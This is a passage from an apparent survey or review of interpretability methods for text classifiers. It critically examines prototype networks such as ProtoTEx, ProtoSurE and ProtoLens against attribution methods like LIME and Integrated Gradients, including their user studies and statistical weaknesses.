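The normalisation step prevents the prototypes from all resembling the same few texts. Das and colleagues looked up the five nearest training texts for each of the 20 prototypes. The 100 results included only 17 different texts without normalisation and 88 with it.

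With BART-large as its encoder, ProtoTEx reached an F1 score of 0.75, averaged over both classes. BART-large with an ordinary final layer also scored 0.75, and BERT-large scored 0.73. Training ProtoTEx without normalisation lowered its score to 0.69, and a simpler version with neither the alternating training stages nor the negative prototype reached only 0.62.

Das and colleagues call ProtoTEx's explanations faithful by design because the prototypes determine the prediction. This is true of the prototypes themselves, but users see nearby training texts instead. Unlike Proto-Trex, ProtoTEx does not move its prototypes onto those texts, so the texts only approximate the prototypes.

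### Did the examples help people?

Das and colleagues collected 540 responses from crowd workers on 20 sentences, half of which the model had misclassified. In the first task, workers judged whether a sentence contained propaganda. They were right 59% of the time without help and 44% of the time when they saw five random training sentences.

The effect of the ProtoTEx examples depended on whether the model was right. When workers saw the examples together with the model's prediction, they were right in 84% of the cases that the model classified correctly and 26% of those it misclassified. The 84% may overstate the benefit, because the 59% covers both kinds of cases, and sentences that are easy for the model may also be easier for people.

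The second task was a simulatability test. Workers were right in 50% of cases with ProtoTEx examples and 43.3% with random ones. But they could also answer that they had no idea, and they did so in 8% of cases with ProtoTEx examples and 23.3% with random ones. Counting only the cases in which workers made a prediction gives

$$\frac{50}{92} = 54\% \quad \text{with ProtoTEx examples}, \qquad \frac{43.3}{76.7} = 56\% \quad \text{with random examples}$$

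The examples thus made workers more willing to guess, but their guesses were no more accurate. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by requiring an answer to every question. The study did not test word highlights, so it cannot show whether prototypes help more than highlights do.

### Shared prototypes for logical fallacies

Sourati, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments*, extended ProtoTEx from two classes to many. They replaced BART with another encoder, Electra, and used 49 positive prototypes and one negative one. The F1 scores below compare the result with Electra alone:

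| Task | ProtoTEx | Electra alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacy or not | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| Four broad classes | 0.695 | 0.764 |
| Thirteen specific classes | 0.574 | 0.599 |

ProtoTEx was less accurate on all three tasks, though it scored higher than Electra alone when both classified arguments about climate change into the four broad classes without further training (0.573 against 0.498).

The prototypes were also less distinct than Sourati and colleagues had expected. Prototype 38, for example, strongly represented "fallacy of logic" and five other classes. They attribute this to overlap between the fallacies, since an argument can appeal both to emotion and to popular opinion even if the dataset gives it only one label. That is plausible, but a user who sees a text near prototype 38 still can't tell which of the six fallacies it is supposed to illustrate.

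Even examples from the correct class varied in quality. For an argument that one should buy a new phone because everyone is getting it, the network retrieved a nearly identical argument about an iPhone. But for "Everyone knows that teenagers are lazy", one retrieved text warned that a housing development would lead to a resort and the loss of the wilderness. The dataset labels both as faulty generalisations, yet the retrieved text does little to explain what is wrong with the claim about teenagers. Performance also depended heavily on the number of prototypes and was best with 50 or 100.

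### Why ProtoTEx dropped out of the comparison

Böck and colleagues used a dataset of 13,922 YouTube comments, about half of them counter speech, with 8,909 for training and 2,785 for testing. ProtoTEx reached an accuracy of 0.52, against 0.50 for random guessing and 0.73 for an ordinary BERT classifier. Its performance also depended strongly on the number of prototypes, and the texts it displayed often came from a class other than the predicted one. It was sensible not to ask people to interpret ProtoTEx, because it had learned almost nothing.

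The thesis gives more detail, including tests on the much easier task of distinguishing German from English, which ordinary BERT solved with an accuracy of 0.997. In several tests, the number of prototypes changed after training:

| Task | Prototypes in training | Prototypes in testing | Accuracy in two test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter speech | 20 | 20 | 0.465, 0.465 |
| Counter speech | 20 | 30 | 0.509, 0.515 |
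| German or English | 20 | 20 | 0.871, 0.871 |
| German or English, longer training | 20 | 20 | 0.980, 0.980 |
| German or English | 20 | 50 | 0.508, 0.492 |
| German or English | 50 | 20 | 0.508, 0.508 |
| German or English | 50 | 50 | 0.377, 0.377 |

The 0.52 in the paper evidently comes from the second row, where the network had 20 prototypes in training and 30 in testing. But prototypes and their weights in the final layer are learned during training, so the ten added for testing must have been untrained. Accuracy differed between the two runs only in the two rows with added prototypes, as one would expect if the new values were random.

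Some of the reported sensitivity to the number of prototypes therefore comes from altering the network after training. This does not explain everything, since ProtoTEx also failed on counter speech with 20 prototypes throughout. With 50 throughout, it did worse than guessing on the language task, which suggests a fault in the implementation or training. However, with 20 prototypes and longer training, ProtoTEx was right 98% of the time.

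The complaint about prototypes from the wrong class has a partly arithmetical explanation. Böck found that only 52% of the displayed texts matched the true class in the network that was 98% accurate. That network had 19 prototypes for one language and one for the other, and it displayed texts for the five nearest prototypes. At least four of those five must belong to the first language. If each prototype lies near texts of its own class, the best possible match on a balanced test set is

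$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 20\% = 60\%$$

The 52% is therefore much closer to the maximum than it appears. A user would still find the display confusing. The original ProtoTEx has the same design, with only one negative prototype, so the other four examples shown for a sentence without propaganda will normally be propaganda.

Böck and colleagues write that both earlier ProtoTEx studies observed the same mismatch. The fallacy study did find retrieved texts from other classes, but Das and colleagues reported that harmless sentences were closest only to the negative prototype and propaganda sentences only to the positive ones.

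The change of encoder, from BART in the original to BERT in the counter-speech version, is another possible cause, but it is unlikely to account for a drop to chance on its own. Das and colleagues tried both encoders and chose BART for its better accuracy. With ordinary final layers, however, their large versions of the two differed by only 0.02 in F1, and BERT reached 73% on the YouTube comments.

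Other prototype networks have worked with BERT. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) built them on BERT, BART and Electra, and found them more resistant to deliberately altered texts than the same encoders with ordinary final layers. Training did not converge when they fine-tuned all layers of the encoder, so they froze every layer except the last. A similar problem may have affected the counter-speech network. Proto-Trex and Proto-lm are also prototype classifiers for text.

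The failure does show a practical disadvantage of prototypes. Böck notes that ProtoTEx had no ready-made library and took time to implement and train, which may be reason enough for someone who already has a good classifier to avoid them. But the failure is not evidence that a properly trained prototype network gives poor explanations.

### Deleting the highest-scored tokens

The remaining three methods explained two BERT classifiers, one for the YouTube comments and one for replies on Twitter. The Twitter dataset is small and unbalanced, with 1,290 counter-speech replies and 223 that support hate. The Twitter classifier's accuracy of 86.2% is only slightly higher than the roughly 85% it would get by always answering "counter speech".

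For the ablation test, Böck and colleagues chose texts of 10 to 30 tokens in which every method gave at least four tokens a positive score. This left 535 YouTube comments and 55 Twitter replies. They deleted the four highest-scored tokens and measured how the probability of the class changed. According to the thesis, they put each token back before deleting the next. The test therefore has the same weakness as occlusion when a text contains redundant words.

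For all three methods, the median change in probability was around zero on both datasets. LIME produced the clearest drops, especially on the Twitter replies. For each text, the researchers also correlated the scores of the deleted tokens with the changes in probability. A negative correlation is good because it means deleting higher-scored tokens caused larger drops. On the Twitter replies, the median correlation was −0.54 for LIME, −0.39 for GlobEnc and −0.16 for Integrated Gradients.

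These correlations are very noisy if each is based on only four tokens. For four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. On the YouTube comments, the correlations for Integrated Gradients and GlobEnc were spread fairly evenly over the whole range, roughly as they would be for random scores. The study did not delete random tokens for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much better than chance any of the methods did.

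As in other deletion tests, LIME may have had an advantage, although Böck limited it to 200 altered copies per text to save computing time. GlobEnc was at a disadvantage because it ignores the class being explained, so removing some of its top tokens may well have raised the probability.

Böck and colleagues cite the film-review study by Bodria and colleagues as partial support only because they reverse its ranking of attention and LIME. The ablation also does not support ranking gradients above attention overall, since GlobEnc had the stronger median correlation on the Twitter replies. The thesis is more cautious than the paper and concludes that none of the three methods should count as faithful.

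### Fourteen people and five sentences

The paper does not give the number of participants in its user study, but the thesis does. There were 14, all of them already familiar with explainable AI. They first read five YouTube comments without explanations and guessed the classifier's prediction. They then saw the same comments with coloured highlights from each of the three methods, without knowing which method was which. Each round therefore produced 70 guesses:

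| Round | Correct guesses | Share correct | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 27 | 38.6% | 3.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 38 | 54.3% | 2.7 |
| LIME | 36 | 51.4% | 3.0 |
| GlobEnc | 36 | 51.4% | 3.5 |

Even with explanations, participants' predictions of the model's output were about as accurate as a coin toss between the two possible answers. Böck and colleagues emphasise that accuracy was at least 12.9 percentage points higher with explanations and conclude that explanations strongly help users to predict the output, but the improvement looks large because participants started well below chance. Each gain would have an uncertainty of about ±16 points even if all 70 guesses in a round were independent, and Integrated Gradients led the other two methods by only two guesses.

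The 12.9 points amount to nine extra correct guesses. Each comment received 14 guesses per round, so all nine could come from participants changing their minds about one of the five comments. The round without explanations always came first, so participants had up to three more chances to think about the same comments. No control group read the comments again without highlights.

The classifier had labelled all five comments correctly, whereas Hase and Bansal had used a balance of right and wrong predictions. Participants could therefore succeed just by recognising counter speech themselves. The low score without explanations suggests that they often disagreed with the dataset's labels, and some later told Böck that they had missed the context of the comments.

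Green marked words that supported the predicted class, whichever class that was, and violet marked words that counted against it, so a mostly green comment could belong to either class. Participants had to infer the prediction from the meaning of the green words. If "wrong" were green in a comment that begins "no you are wrong", for example, they might guess that the classifier had recognised an objection. Five comments cannot be split evenly between two classes, so anyone who mistook green for a sign of counter speech would have done well or badly depending on how many of them were counter speech.

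The coding of the labels is a more serious concern. In the thesis's examples of YouTube comments, 0 stands for counter speech and 1 for other comments, but the questions for the second part of the user study reverse the two labels. This may be only an error in the write-up. If the same error affected the scoring, however, the result would be reversed, with 61.4% of guesses correct without explanations and 46% to 49% with them. The unusually low score in the first round makes this worth checking.

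Böck and colleagues were surprised that participants were most confident without explanations. But if the scoring is right, the participants' confidence in that round was misplaced, and their lower confidence with explanations was an improvement.

### Ratings and displays

In the second part of the study, the same people saw five other comments with the true label, the prediction and the explanations. They rated each method from 1 to 5:

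| Criterion | LIME | Integrated Gradients | GlobEnc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 3.43 | 3.00 | 2.79 |
| Sufficiency | 3.07 | 2.76 | 2.24 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.89 | 2.54 | 2.24 |
| Satisfaction | 2.79 | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 3.26 | 2.79 | 2.19 |

LIME received the highest ratings on all five criteria, but they were close to the middle of the scale. Its lead over GlobEnc was statistically significant on all five. Its lead over Integrated Gradients was significant on four, with p-values between 0.028 and 0.049.

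These p-values are probably too low. With 14 participants, the two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test used here cannot give a p-value below 0.00012, or 0.00037 after correction for three comparisons, yet two of the published corrected values are 0.0001. The analysis therefore seems to have treated each person's five ratings as independent, although some people gave consistently higher ratings than others. LIME's advantage over GlobEnc is large enough that it may well remain significant in a stricter analysis, but its advantage over Integrated Gradients may not.

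The ratings may also reflect how the explanations were displayed. In the guessing task, all methods used the same green and violet highlights, and LIME and GlobEnc led to the same number of correct guesses. In the rating task, each method had its original display, and LIME's also showed the predicted probabilities and the weights of individual words. Böck suggests that some participants may have preferred LIME because they had used it before.

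## Newer prototype models measured against attribution methods

A prototype network such as Proto-Trex or ProtoTEx can explain only its own decisions. ProtoSurE trains a prototype network to imitate an existing language model, so that it can explain that model's decisions. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) compares ProtoSurE with four attribution methods. ProtoSurE had the best average on every measure that applied to all five methods. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) is the conference version of the 2025 paper, with some extra experiments and a few changed numbers.

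ProtoSurE's lead, however, is weak evidence for prototypes. The tests delete whole sentences, which suits a method that works at the sentence level, and they don't evaluate the prototypes themselves.

### How ProtoSurE imitates a language model

LIME also trains a surrogate, but a new one for every text. ProtoSurE is a single surrogate for a whole dataset. Training it takes six steps:

1. The language model labels about 2,000 texts. For film reviews, the prompt tells it to answer only A (positive) or B (negative). The true labels play no part.
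2. An attribution method scores the tokens of each text. Wei and colleagues use a relevancy map, which passes gradients for the predicted class back through the language model's attention layers.
3. A program splits each text into sentences, and a separate text encoder turns their tokens into vectors.
4. An attention layer combines the token vectors of sentence $i$ into one vector $h_i$, with extra weight for tokens that scored highly in step 2.
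5. A clustering algorithm groups similar training sentences, and the centres of the groups become the first prototypes $p_k$.
6. Training adjusts the prototypes and the rest of the network until its labels match the language model's as closely as possible. Two smaller terms pull each prototype towards a training sentence and push the prototypes apart.

Apart from any constant, the surrogate's score for class $c$ is

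$$\sum_i \sum_k w_{ck}\cos(h_i, p_k)$$

In the paper's example, one sentence in a hotel review praises a spotless room. It has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness, whose weight for "positive" is 0.95, so it contributes 0.87. Sentences about service and breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45.

These prototypes determine the surrogate's decision, which is not always the language model's. The two disagreed on about 10% of texts overall, and on 30% for one model and dataset. In those cases the explanation justifies a label that the language model did not give. Even high agreement may not show that the surrogate and the language model decide for the same reasons. ProtoSurE matched Llama-3.1-8B on 98.4% of hotel reviews, but two accurate sentiment classifiers will agree on most reviews anyway. Neither version of the paper reports agreement separately for the reviews that the language model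 gets wrong.

Step 2 means that ProtoSurE depends on the kind of method it competes with, though probably not by much. The token scores, rescaled to add up to 1 within each sentence, enter the attention layer as an added term $\hat r$:

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + \hat r\right)$$

If one token in a 20-token sentence has half of the total relevancy score, and all the tokens would otherwise receive equal attention, its share of the attention rises from 5% to only 7.8%. A second softmax then converts the attention into the weights that produce the sentence vector, which reduces the token's share to 5.1%.

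Removing the relevancy map lowered agreement with the language models by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points on average. This small effect is uncertain, because for Llama-3.2-3B on consumer complaints, the version without the map reached 86.6% in this experiment, while the full model reached 80.1% in the main experiment.

Wei and colleagues did not repeat the deletion tests without the map or include the map among the competing methods. If the map's token scores did just as well after conversion to sentence scores, the prototypes would add nothing to faithfulness.

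### The results on six shared measures

The competing methods were SHAP, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT, which passes back the difference between each neuron's activation and its activation for a reference input. They were applied to four open language models from 2023 to early 2025, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The texts were film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries from DBPedia and complaints about financial products. The entries and the complaints each had four classes.

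Agreement with the language model was the seventh measure, but only ProtoSurE makes predictions, so the comparison rests on the other six. The table averages the results for the three language models in the conference paper's main table:

| Measure | ProtoSurE | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 0.175 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.128 | 0.114 |
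| Sufficiency (low is good) | 0.130 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.162 | 0.166 |
| Share of sentences to delete before the label changes (low is good) | 0.700 | 0.722 | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.758 |
| Share of labels that change without the top sentence (high is good) | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.125 | 0.116 | 0.113 |
| Deletion correlation (high is good) | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.056 | 0.017 |
| Insertion correlation (high is good) | 0.335 | 0.327 | 0.324 | 0.312 | 0.307 |

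Deletion correlation compares the sentence scores with the drops in probability from deleting each sentence alone. Insertion correlation measures how steadily the probability rises as sentences are added back one at a time, starting with the least important.

The paper gives ProtoSurE's average comprehensiveness as 0.192, but the twelve results it reports for ProtoSurE average 0.175. ProtoSurE still leads with the corrected average. Its lead in insertion correlation is less secure, because most of it comes from Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia, where the numbers changed between the two versions of the paper. ProtoSurE's result there rose from 0.422 to 0.591, and that of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.413 to 0.513. With the older numbers, the two methods' averages would be nearly tied, at 0.320 and 0.319. Several deletion correlations in the same column fell by exactly 0.100. The main text does not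 explain these changes.

This table omits the fourth language model, Mistral-7B. In the 2025 version, ProtoSurE had worse sufficiency for Mistral than Integrated Gradients on film reviews (0.152 against 0.098) and hotel reviews (0.136 against 0.086), but more than twice the comprehensiveness.

Neither version includes random scores or confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell how much better than chance a deletion correlation of 0.100 is. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on hotel reviews. ProtoSurE again did best, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.005 and its deletion correlation was −0.239. The other methods' correlations ranged from −0.289 to −0.368, so all the methods, including ProtoSurE, tended to give higher scores to sentences whose removal mattered less.

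### Turning token scores into sentence scores

ProtoSurE scores sentences directly. The other four methods score tokens, so Wei and colleagues averaged the token scores within each sentence. They also tried the sum and the maximum but found that the mean gave "the most reasonable results". They do not report results for the sum or the maximum.

Averaging word scores penalises long sentences. If "Awful." scores 0.20 and the word scores in a 20-word sentence add up to 1.00, the long sentence averages only 0.05 and ranks below the short one. But the test deletes whole sentences, so the total effect matters, not the average. For methods with completeness, such as Integrated Gradients, summing the scores at least preserves the total.

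Neither rule handles redundant words correctly. If "dull" and "awful" from the earlier film review are in the same sentence, token occlusion gives that sentence a total of only 0.06 and an even lower mean, although removing the whole sentence would change the label.

Occlusion and SHAP did not need their token scores averaged by sentence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also averages token scores this way, but notes that methods based on altering the text can score sentences directly. Occlusion would delete one sentence at a time and score it by the resulting drop. The deletion correlation compares a method's scores with these same drops, so occlusion's correlation would be 1, compared with ProtoSurE's 0.100.

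Sentence occlusion would also be impossible to beat at finding the one sentence whose removal changes the label, at least with two classes. The label changes when the predicted class's probability falls below one half, and removing the sentence that lowers it most is the most likely to cause that. For a review of ten sentences, this takes eleven runs of the language model. SHAP would also benefit from using sentences instead of tokens. Wei and colleagues allowed it 1,000 altered copies per text, which is very few for hundreds of tokens but nearly as many as the 1,024 possible combinations of ten sentences.

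Other research confirms that the conversion matters. *TokenShapley* (2025) sums Shapley values, which preserves their total. *More Than Words* (2021) obtained sentence scores directly and by summing token scores from Integrated Gradients. The summed scores varied more than the token scores, but the direct scores did not.

The comparison is therefore biased towards ProtoSurE, and a fair one might well reverse the result. Sentences may still be a better unit for readers than tokens, but that would be a reason to use any method that scores sentences.

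### ProtoLens: prototypes for parts of sentences

Wei and Zhu (2025), two of the three researchers behind ProtoSurE, also built ProtoLens, a classifier that explains its own predictions. They wanted explanations finer than a sentence because one sentence can contain both praise and criticism, as in "The visuals were stunning, but the plot was too predictable."

For each prototype, ProtoLens looks for the part of the text that fits it best:

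1. It divides the text into short runs of words, usually five, and measures the cosine similarity of each run to the prototype.
2. A small network describes where in the text the similarity is high, using several bell curves with different centres and widths.
3. The curve with the largest weight determines the span, which extends from $\mu - \sigma$ to $\mu + \sigma$, where $\mu$ is the curve's centre and $\sigma$ its width.
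4. The encoder turns this span into a vector and compares it with the prototype. A logistic regression combines the similarities for all prototypes into a prediction.

During training, ProtoLens keeps moving its prototypes towards real sentences. In each round, it averages the three most similar sentences from a list of typical training sentences. With $c_k$ for this average, $d_k$ for its distance from the prototype $p_k$, and $u_k$ for the direction from $p_k$ to $c_k$, the new prototype is

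$$p_k' = \omega_k\,(p_k + \tau u_k) + (1-\omega_k)\,c_k, \qquad \omega_k = \operatorname{sigmoid}\bigl(\gamma(d_k - \tau)\bigr)$$

The constant $\tau$ is the step size, and $\gamma$ sets how abruptly the rule switches between moving a distant prototype by about $\tau$ and moving a close one almost onto $c_k$. Proto-Trex moves each prototype onto a single training text, whereas a ProtoLens prototype approximates an average of three sentences, so no sentence ProtoLens displays is exactly what the model uses.

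ProtoLens was the most accurate model on all seven datasets. Four of them show the pattern:

| Model | Film reviews | Amazon reviews | Hotel reviews | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoLens | 0.903 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 |
| MPNet, its encoder, without prototypes | 0.846 | 0.899 | 0.961 | 0.991 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.877 | 0.830 | 0.905 | 0.993 |
| ProtoryNet | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.991 |
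| Llama-3-8b (2024), no training examples | 0.813 | 0.767 | 0.787 | 0.768 |

The results support the claim that prototypes need not reduce accuracy, but not the claim that they improve it. MPNet does worse on film reviews than a model that only counts words, which suggests that it was poorly trained. For comparison, Wu and Ong's BERT classifier had reached 89.0% on IMDb. Llama-3-8b was at an even greater disadvantage. The prompt that Wei and Zhu say they used in all experiments describes the input as a movie review and allows only the answers "Positive" and "Negative". That prompt cannot be right for DBPedia, where the classes are people, animals, buildings and natural places.

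Wei and Zhu ran no deletion test or user study of the explanations. They report that accuracy on film reviews falls to 0.886 without the alignment step and conclude that alignment is essential for interpretability, but accuracy does not measure interpretability.

The examples in Wei and Zhu (2024), *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, show why such a measure is needed. In one negative review, ProtoLens matches "cheap special effects" to sentences about poorly made special effects, with a similarity of 0.657. In the same review, it matches "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to a prototype whose sentences include one from a viewer who stopped halfway through. This similarity is slightly higher, at 0.676, although the two viewers did opposite things. A reader may accept the match because both sound like complaints,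 or may reject it, and the similarity score is not enough to decide whether the match is good.

### Sarcasm detection

Wen and Rezapour (2025), in *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection*, apply prototypes to a task where word scores may help little, because a sarcastic comment may contain no word that signals sarcasm. Their model compares each comment with 20 prototypes per class. It also separates the openly emotional words from the rest of the comment and compares both parts with separate sentiment prototypes. An extra term in training leads the model to associate sarcasm with opposite sentiments in the two parts.

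The prototype model with RoBERTa-large as its encoder reached 82.4% accuracy on Reddit comments, compared with 81.0% for the best earlier model. The comparison does not include RoBERTa-large with an ordinary final layer, so the effect of the prototypes on accuracy is unknown.

The evidence about explanations consists of two examples. In one, the input is a sarcastic reply to news of a proposed cigarette ban, saying that drug prohibition always works so well. The closest prototype is a comment on plain cigarette packaging, "I'm sure that'll stop people from smoking." The match is convincing, but Wen and Rezapour highlighted the shared key words by hand. They conclude that prototypes are more intuitive than word scores, but they did not test LIME, SHAP or any other attribution method. They also acknowledge that they give no examples of reasoning with the sentiment prototypes, even though these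 contribute to the prediction.

### Prototypes inside language models

The newest models build prototypes into the language model. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replace self-attention with a module based on prototypes, some of which come to represent nameable concepts such as "woman". Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, keep the Transformer and change its last step. Their model, PRISM, splits the final vector $z$ into a few prototypes and a remainder $r$, so that the logits for the next word become

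$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,(W p_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the similarity of prototype $p_i$ to $z$, or zero if the prototype is not among the most similar. This equation would hold even for random prototypes, because $r$ absorbs whatever they miss. The explanation is therefore only as complete as $r$ is small, and the training objective includes a penalty for large remainders.

PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters either beat ordinary models of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points of their average accuracy. Ley and colleagues report that PRISM traces outputs to training examples about 500 times as fast as the other methods they tested, with the same memory. Their comparison does not cover methods that explain an output by scoring the words in its input.

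### A common scale for prototypes and word scores

The deletion tests of ProtoSurE use only its ranking of the input sentences, so replacing every displayed prototype with a random training sentence would leave all six scores unchanged. The tests would therefore not detect a problem like that of the counter-speech version of ProtoTEx, which often showed texts from the wrong class.

They would also miss a match on the wrong aspect of a sentence. The 2025 version of the hotel example includes a sentence criticising the meagre breakfast buffet but praising the coffee. It matches the breakfast prototype with a similarity of 0.75 and counts as 0.45 in favour of "positive", despite the complaint. The conference paper gives the same similarity for a different sentence, which says that breakfast exceeded expectations, so the example may be an illustration rather than real output.

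Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, offer a dedicated test called ProtoScore. They designed it mainly for time series, such as recordings of heartbeats, and tried it on two prototype methods from other researchers. It averages nine scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | How often an input and its prototype receive the same prediction |
| Consistency | Whether retraining produces similar prototypes |
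| Continuity | Whether the nearest prototype stays the same after small changes to the input |
| Contrastivity | How far apart the prototypes are |
| Covariate complexity | Whether each prototype belongs clearly to one group of similar inputs |
| Compactness | How few prototypes there are |
| Confidence | How close inputs are to their nearest prototype |
| Input completeness | How many groups in the data have a representative prototype |
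| Cohesion | How clearly the model separates the groups |

Several of these would be useful for text. To test correctness, one could give the displayed training sentence to the language model and check whether the model assigns it the same label as the input. ProtoScore itself needs a decoder to turn vectors back into inputs, and ProtoSurE and ProtoLens don't have one.

The average can hide serious faults. On heartbeat data, one model had perfect scores for correctness and continuity but zero for input completeness, because none of its prototypes was close enough to the centre of a group. Its total was still 0.59. The scores can also conflict with other tests. Compactness for $M$ prototypes is

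$$e^{-0.08\,(M-1)}$$

which gives 0.79 for 4 prototypes, 0.22 for 20 and practically zero for 1,000. Yet ProtoSurE's results in the deletion tests generally improved as the number of prototypes rose to 1,000.

Confidence is $e^{-\bar d}$, where $\bar d$ is the average distance between inputs and their nearest prototypes, so it depends on the size of the vectors. If $\bar d$ is 0.5, the score is 0.61. Dividing all vectors by ten raises the score to 0.95, although a model that compares vectors only by angle would still make the same predictions.

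Monke and colleagues leave out two properties that only people can judge. These are coherence, which is whether an explanation fits what its readers already know, and whether it suits their needs and expertise. The mismatch between the viewer who watched for two hours and the one who gave up halfway concerns coherence, so ProtoScore would not detect it either.

ProtoScore does not provide a common scale for prototypes and word scores. Monke and colleagues hope to make it possible to compare the two but concede that this is difficult, because each type of explanation needs its own definition of the same property. For example, continuity means a stable choice of prototype for prototype explanations and stable word scores for attributions, so a continuity score of 0.9 need not be equally good for both.

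Simulatability tests such as those of Hase and Bansal avoid this problem. The ProtoSurE, ProtoLens and sarcasm model papers evaluate their own methods, and none reports such a test.

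## Weaknesses that literature surveys report for attribution methods

Literature surveys report largely the same weaknesses in attribution methods, and most of these criticisms are sound in principle. It is less clear how much they matter for a Transformer classifier, because surveys rarely report effect sizes. Two studies from late 2026 provide some of them.

### How much space the surveys give to prototypes

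Lyu and colleagues reviewed more than 110 methods and sorted them into five families. For each family, they recorded when the explanation arises, what access to the model it needs, whether it covers one prediction or the whole model, and what form it takes. The table condenses their findings:

| Family | Timing and access | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to training examples | After the prediction, with access to the model's vectors | Intuitive, no retraining | Does not show how the model learned what counts as similar, or which words mattered |
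| Internal structures, mainly attention | After the prediction, with internal access | Cheap, can show links between words | Doubtful causal effect on the prediction |
| Gradients and relevance propagation | After the prediction, with internal access | Fairly cheap, follows the whole computation | Unstable scores, hard to apply to anything more abstract than tokens |
| Deletion and replacement, including LIME and SHAP | After the prediction, often without internal access | Measures causal effects | Expensive, creates nonsensical texts, can miss combinations of words |
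| Self-explanatory models | Together with the prediction | Explanation is part of the model | Parts may not work as intended, possible loss of accuracy |

Lyu and colleagues decline to name the most faithful family of explanation methods, because the methods within each family differ so much and there is no accepted standard for measuring faithfulness.

Prototype networks are not classified as a separate family. They show training examples, as methods in the first family do, but their explanations are built into the model, as in the last family. The discussion of similarity covers only three studies. The study closest to a prototype network replaced a trained classifier's final layer with a comparison to the nearest training texts, so every training text could serve as a reference point.

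In their survey, Lyu and colleagues object that similarity methods show readers which texts the model treats as similar, but not why. This objection applies fully to prototypes. They also question whether the displayed examples have any causal connection with the prediction. That objection applies less to prototype networks, because their similarities determine the prediction by design.

Other surveys cover prototypes even less. *The Explainability of Transformers* (Fantozzi and Naldi, 2024) reviews 95 papers and classifies methods by whether they use activations, attention, gradients, perturbation, or some combination of these. This scheme has no class for prototypes. It was adapted from a classification for image Transformers that did have a class for inherently explainable methods, where prototypes would have fitted.

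*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 methods for language models, none of which uses prototypes. For encoders, it includes only two attribution methods, LIME and a version of SHAP, although gradients and relevance propagation did well in several of the comparisons on BERT.

Two surveys left prototypes out, for different reasons. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) excluded all example-based methods because only a few early studies had applied them to language. That reason is weaker now that ProtoTEx, Proto-lm and ProtoLens have appeared. *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) excluded the prototype model ProtoryNet because it is not a post hoc method. This fits the survey's aim of explaining existing classifiers, but its results therefore cannot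 show whether prototypes avoid the problems of word scores.

### Gradients that fluctuate or vanish

A gradient measures the slope at a single point, and a function can have a steady trend but a very uneven slope. Take

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

A function can stay within 0.01 of $x$ while its slope swings between −9 and 11, so two almost identical inputs can have gradients with opposite signs. The SmoothGrad method tries to remedy this by averaging gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input. Lyu and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad's inventors judged the results only by how readable they looked. They also concede that noisy scores may reflect erratic behaviour of the model itself, in which case smoothing would hide that behaviour.

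Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained a small neural network to recognise sentiment from 116 features, which are recurring patterns in GPT-2's activations. They scored the features with several methods, then strengthened each feature and measured how much GPT-2's output changed. The correlation between scores and effects was 0.20 for gradients at a single point and 0.28 for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path. With only 116 features, this difference could easily be due to chance.

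The complaint about vanishing gradients needs a distinction. For a classifier with two classes, let $z$ be the difference between the two logits and $p$ the probability of the predicted class. Then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 to 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.99, so a confident prediction shrinks the gradients about 25-fold. But it shrinks them equally for every word in the text, so the ranking of the words stays the same. Using the gradient of $z$ instead avoids this shrinkage. Saturation of individual neurons deeper in the network is more serious because it can shrink the gradients for some words more than others.

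Lyu and colleagues also object that a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, not how much the feature contributes. In a linear model, the gradient is the weight $w_i$ but the contribution is $w_i x_i$. By this argument, gradient times input should work better, but Bastings and colleagues found that the norm of the plain gradient did much better on BERT. The size of $x_i$ has no obvious meaning for a word embedding, which may be why the argument does not carry over.

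### Saturation and the deletion of single words

Saturation is also a problem for methods that delete words, and the evidence for this is more direct. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) examined seven decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. These models are often extremely confident, and at high confidence a substantial loss of evidence changes the probability only slightly. In an illustration, deleting one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

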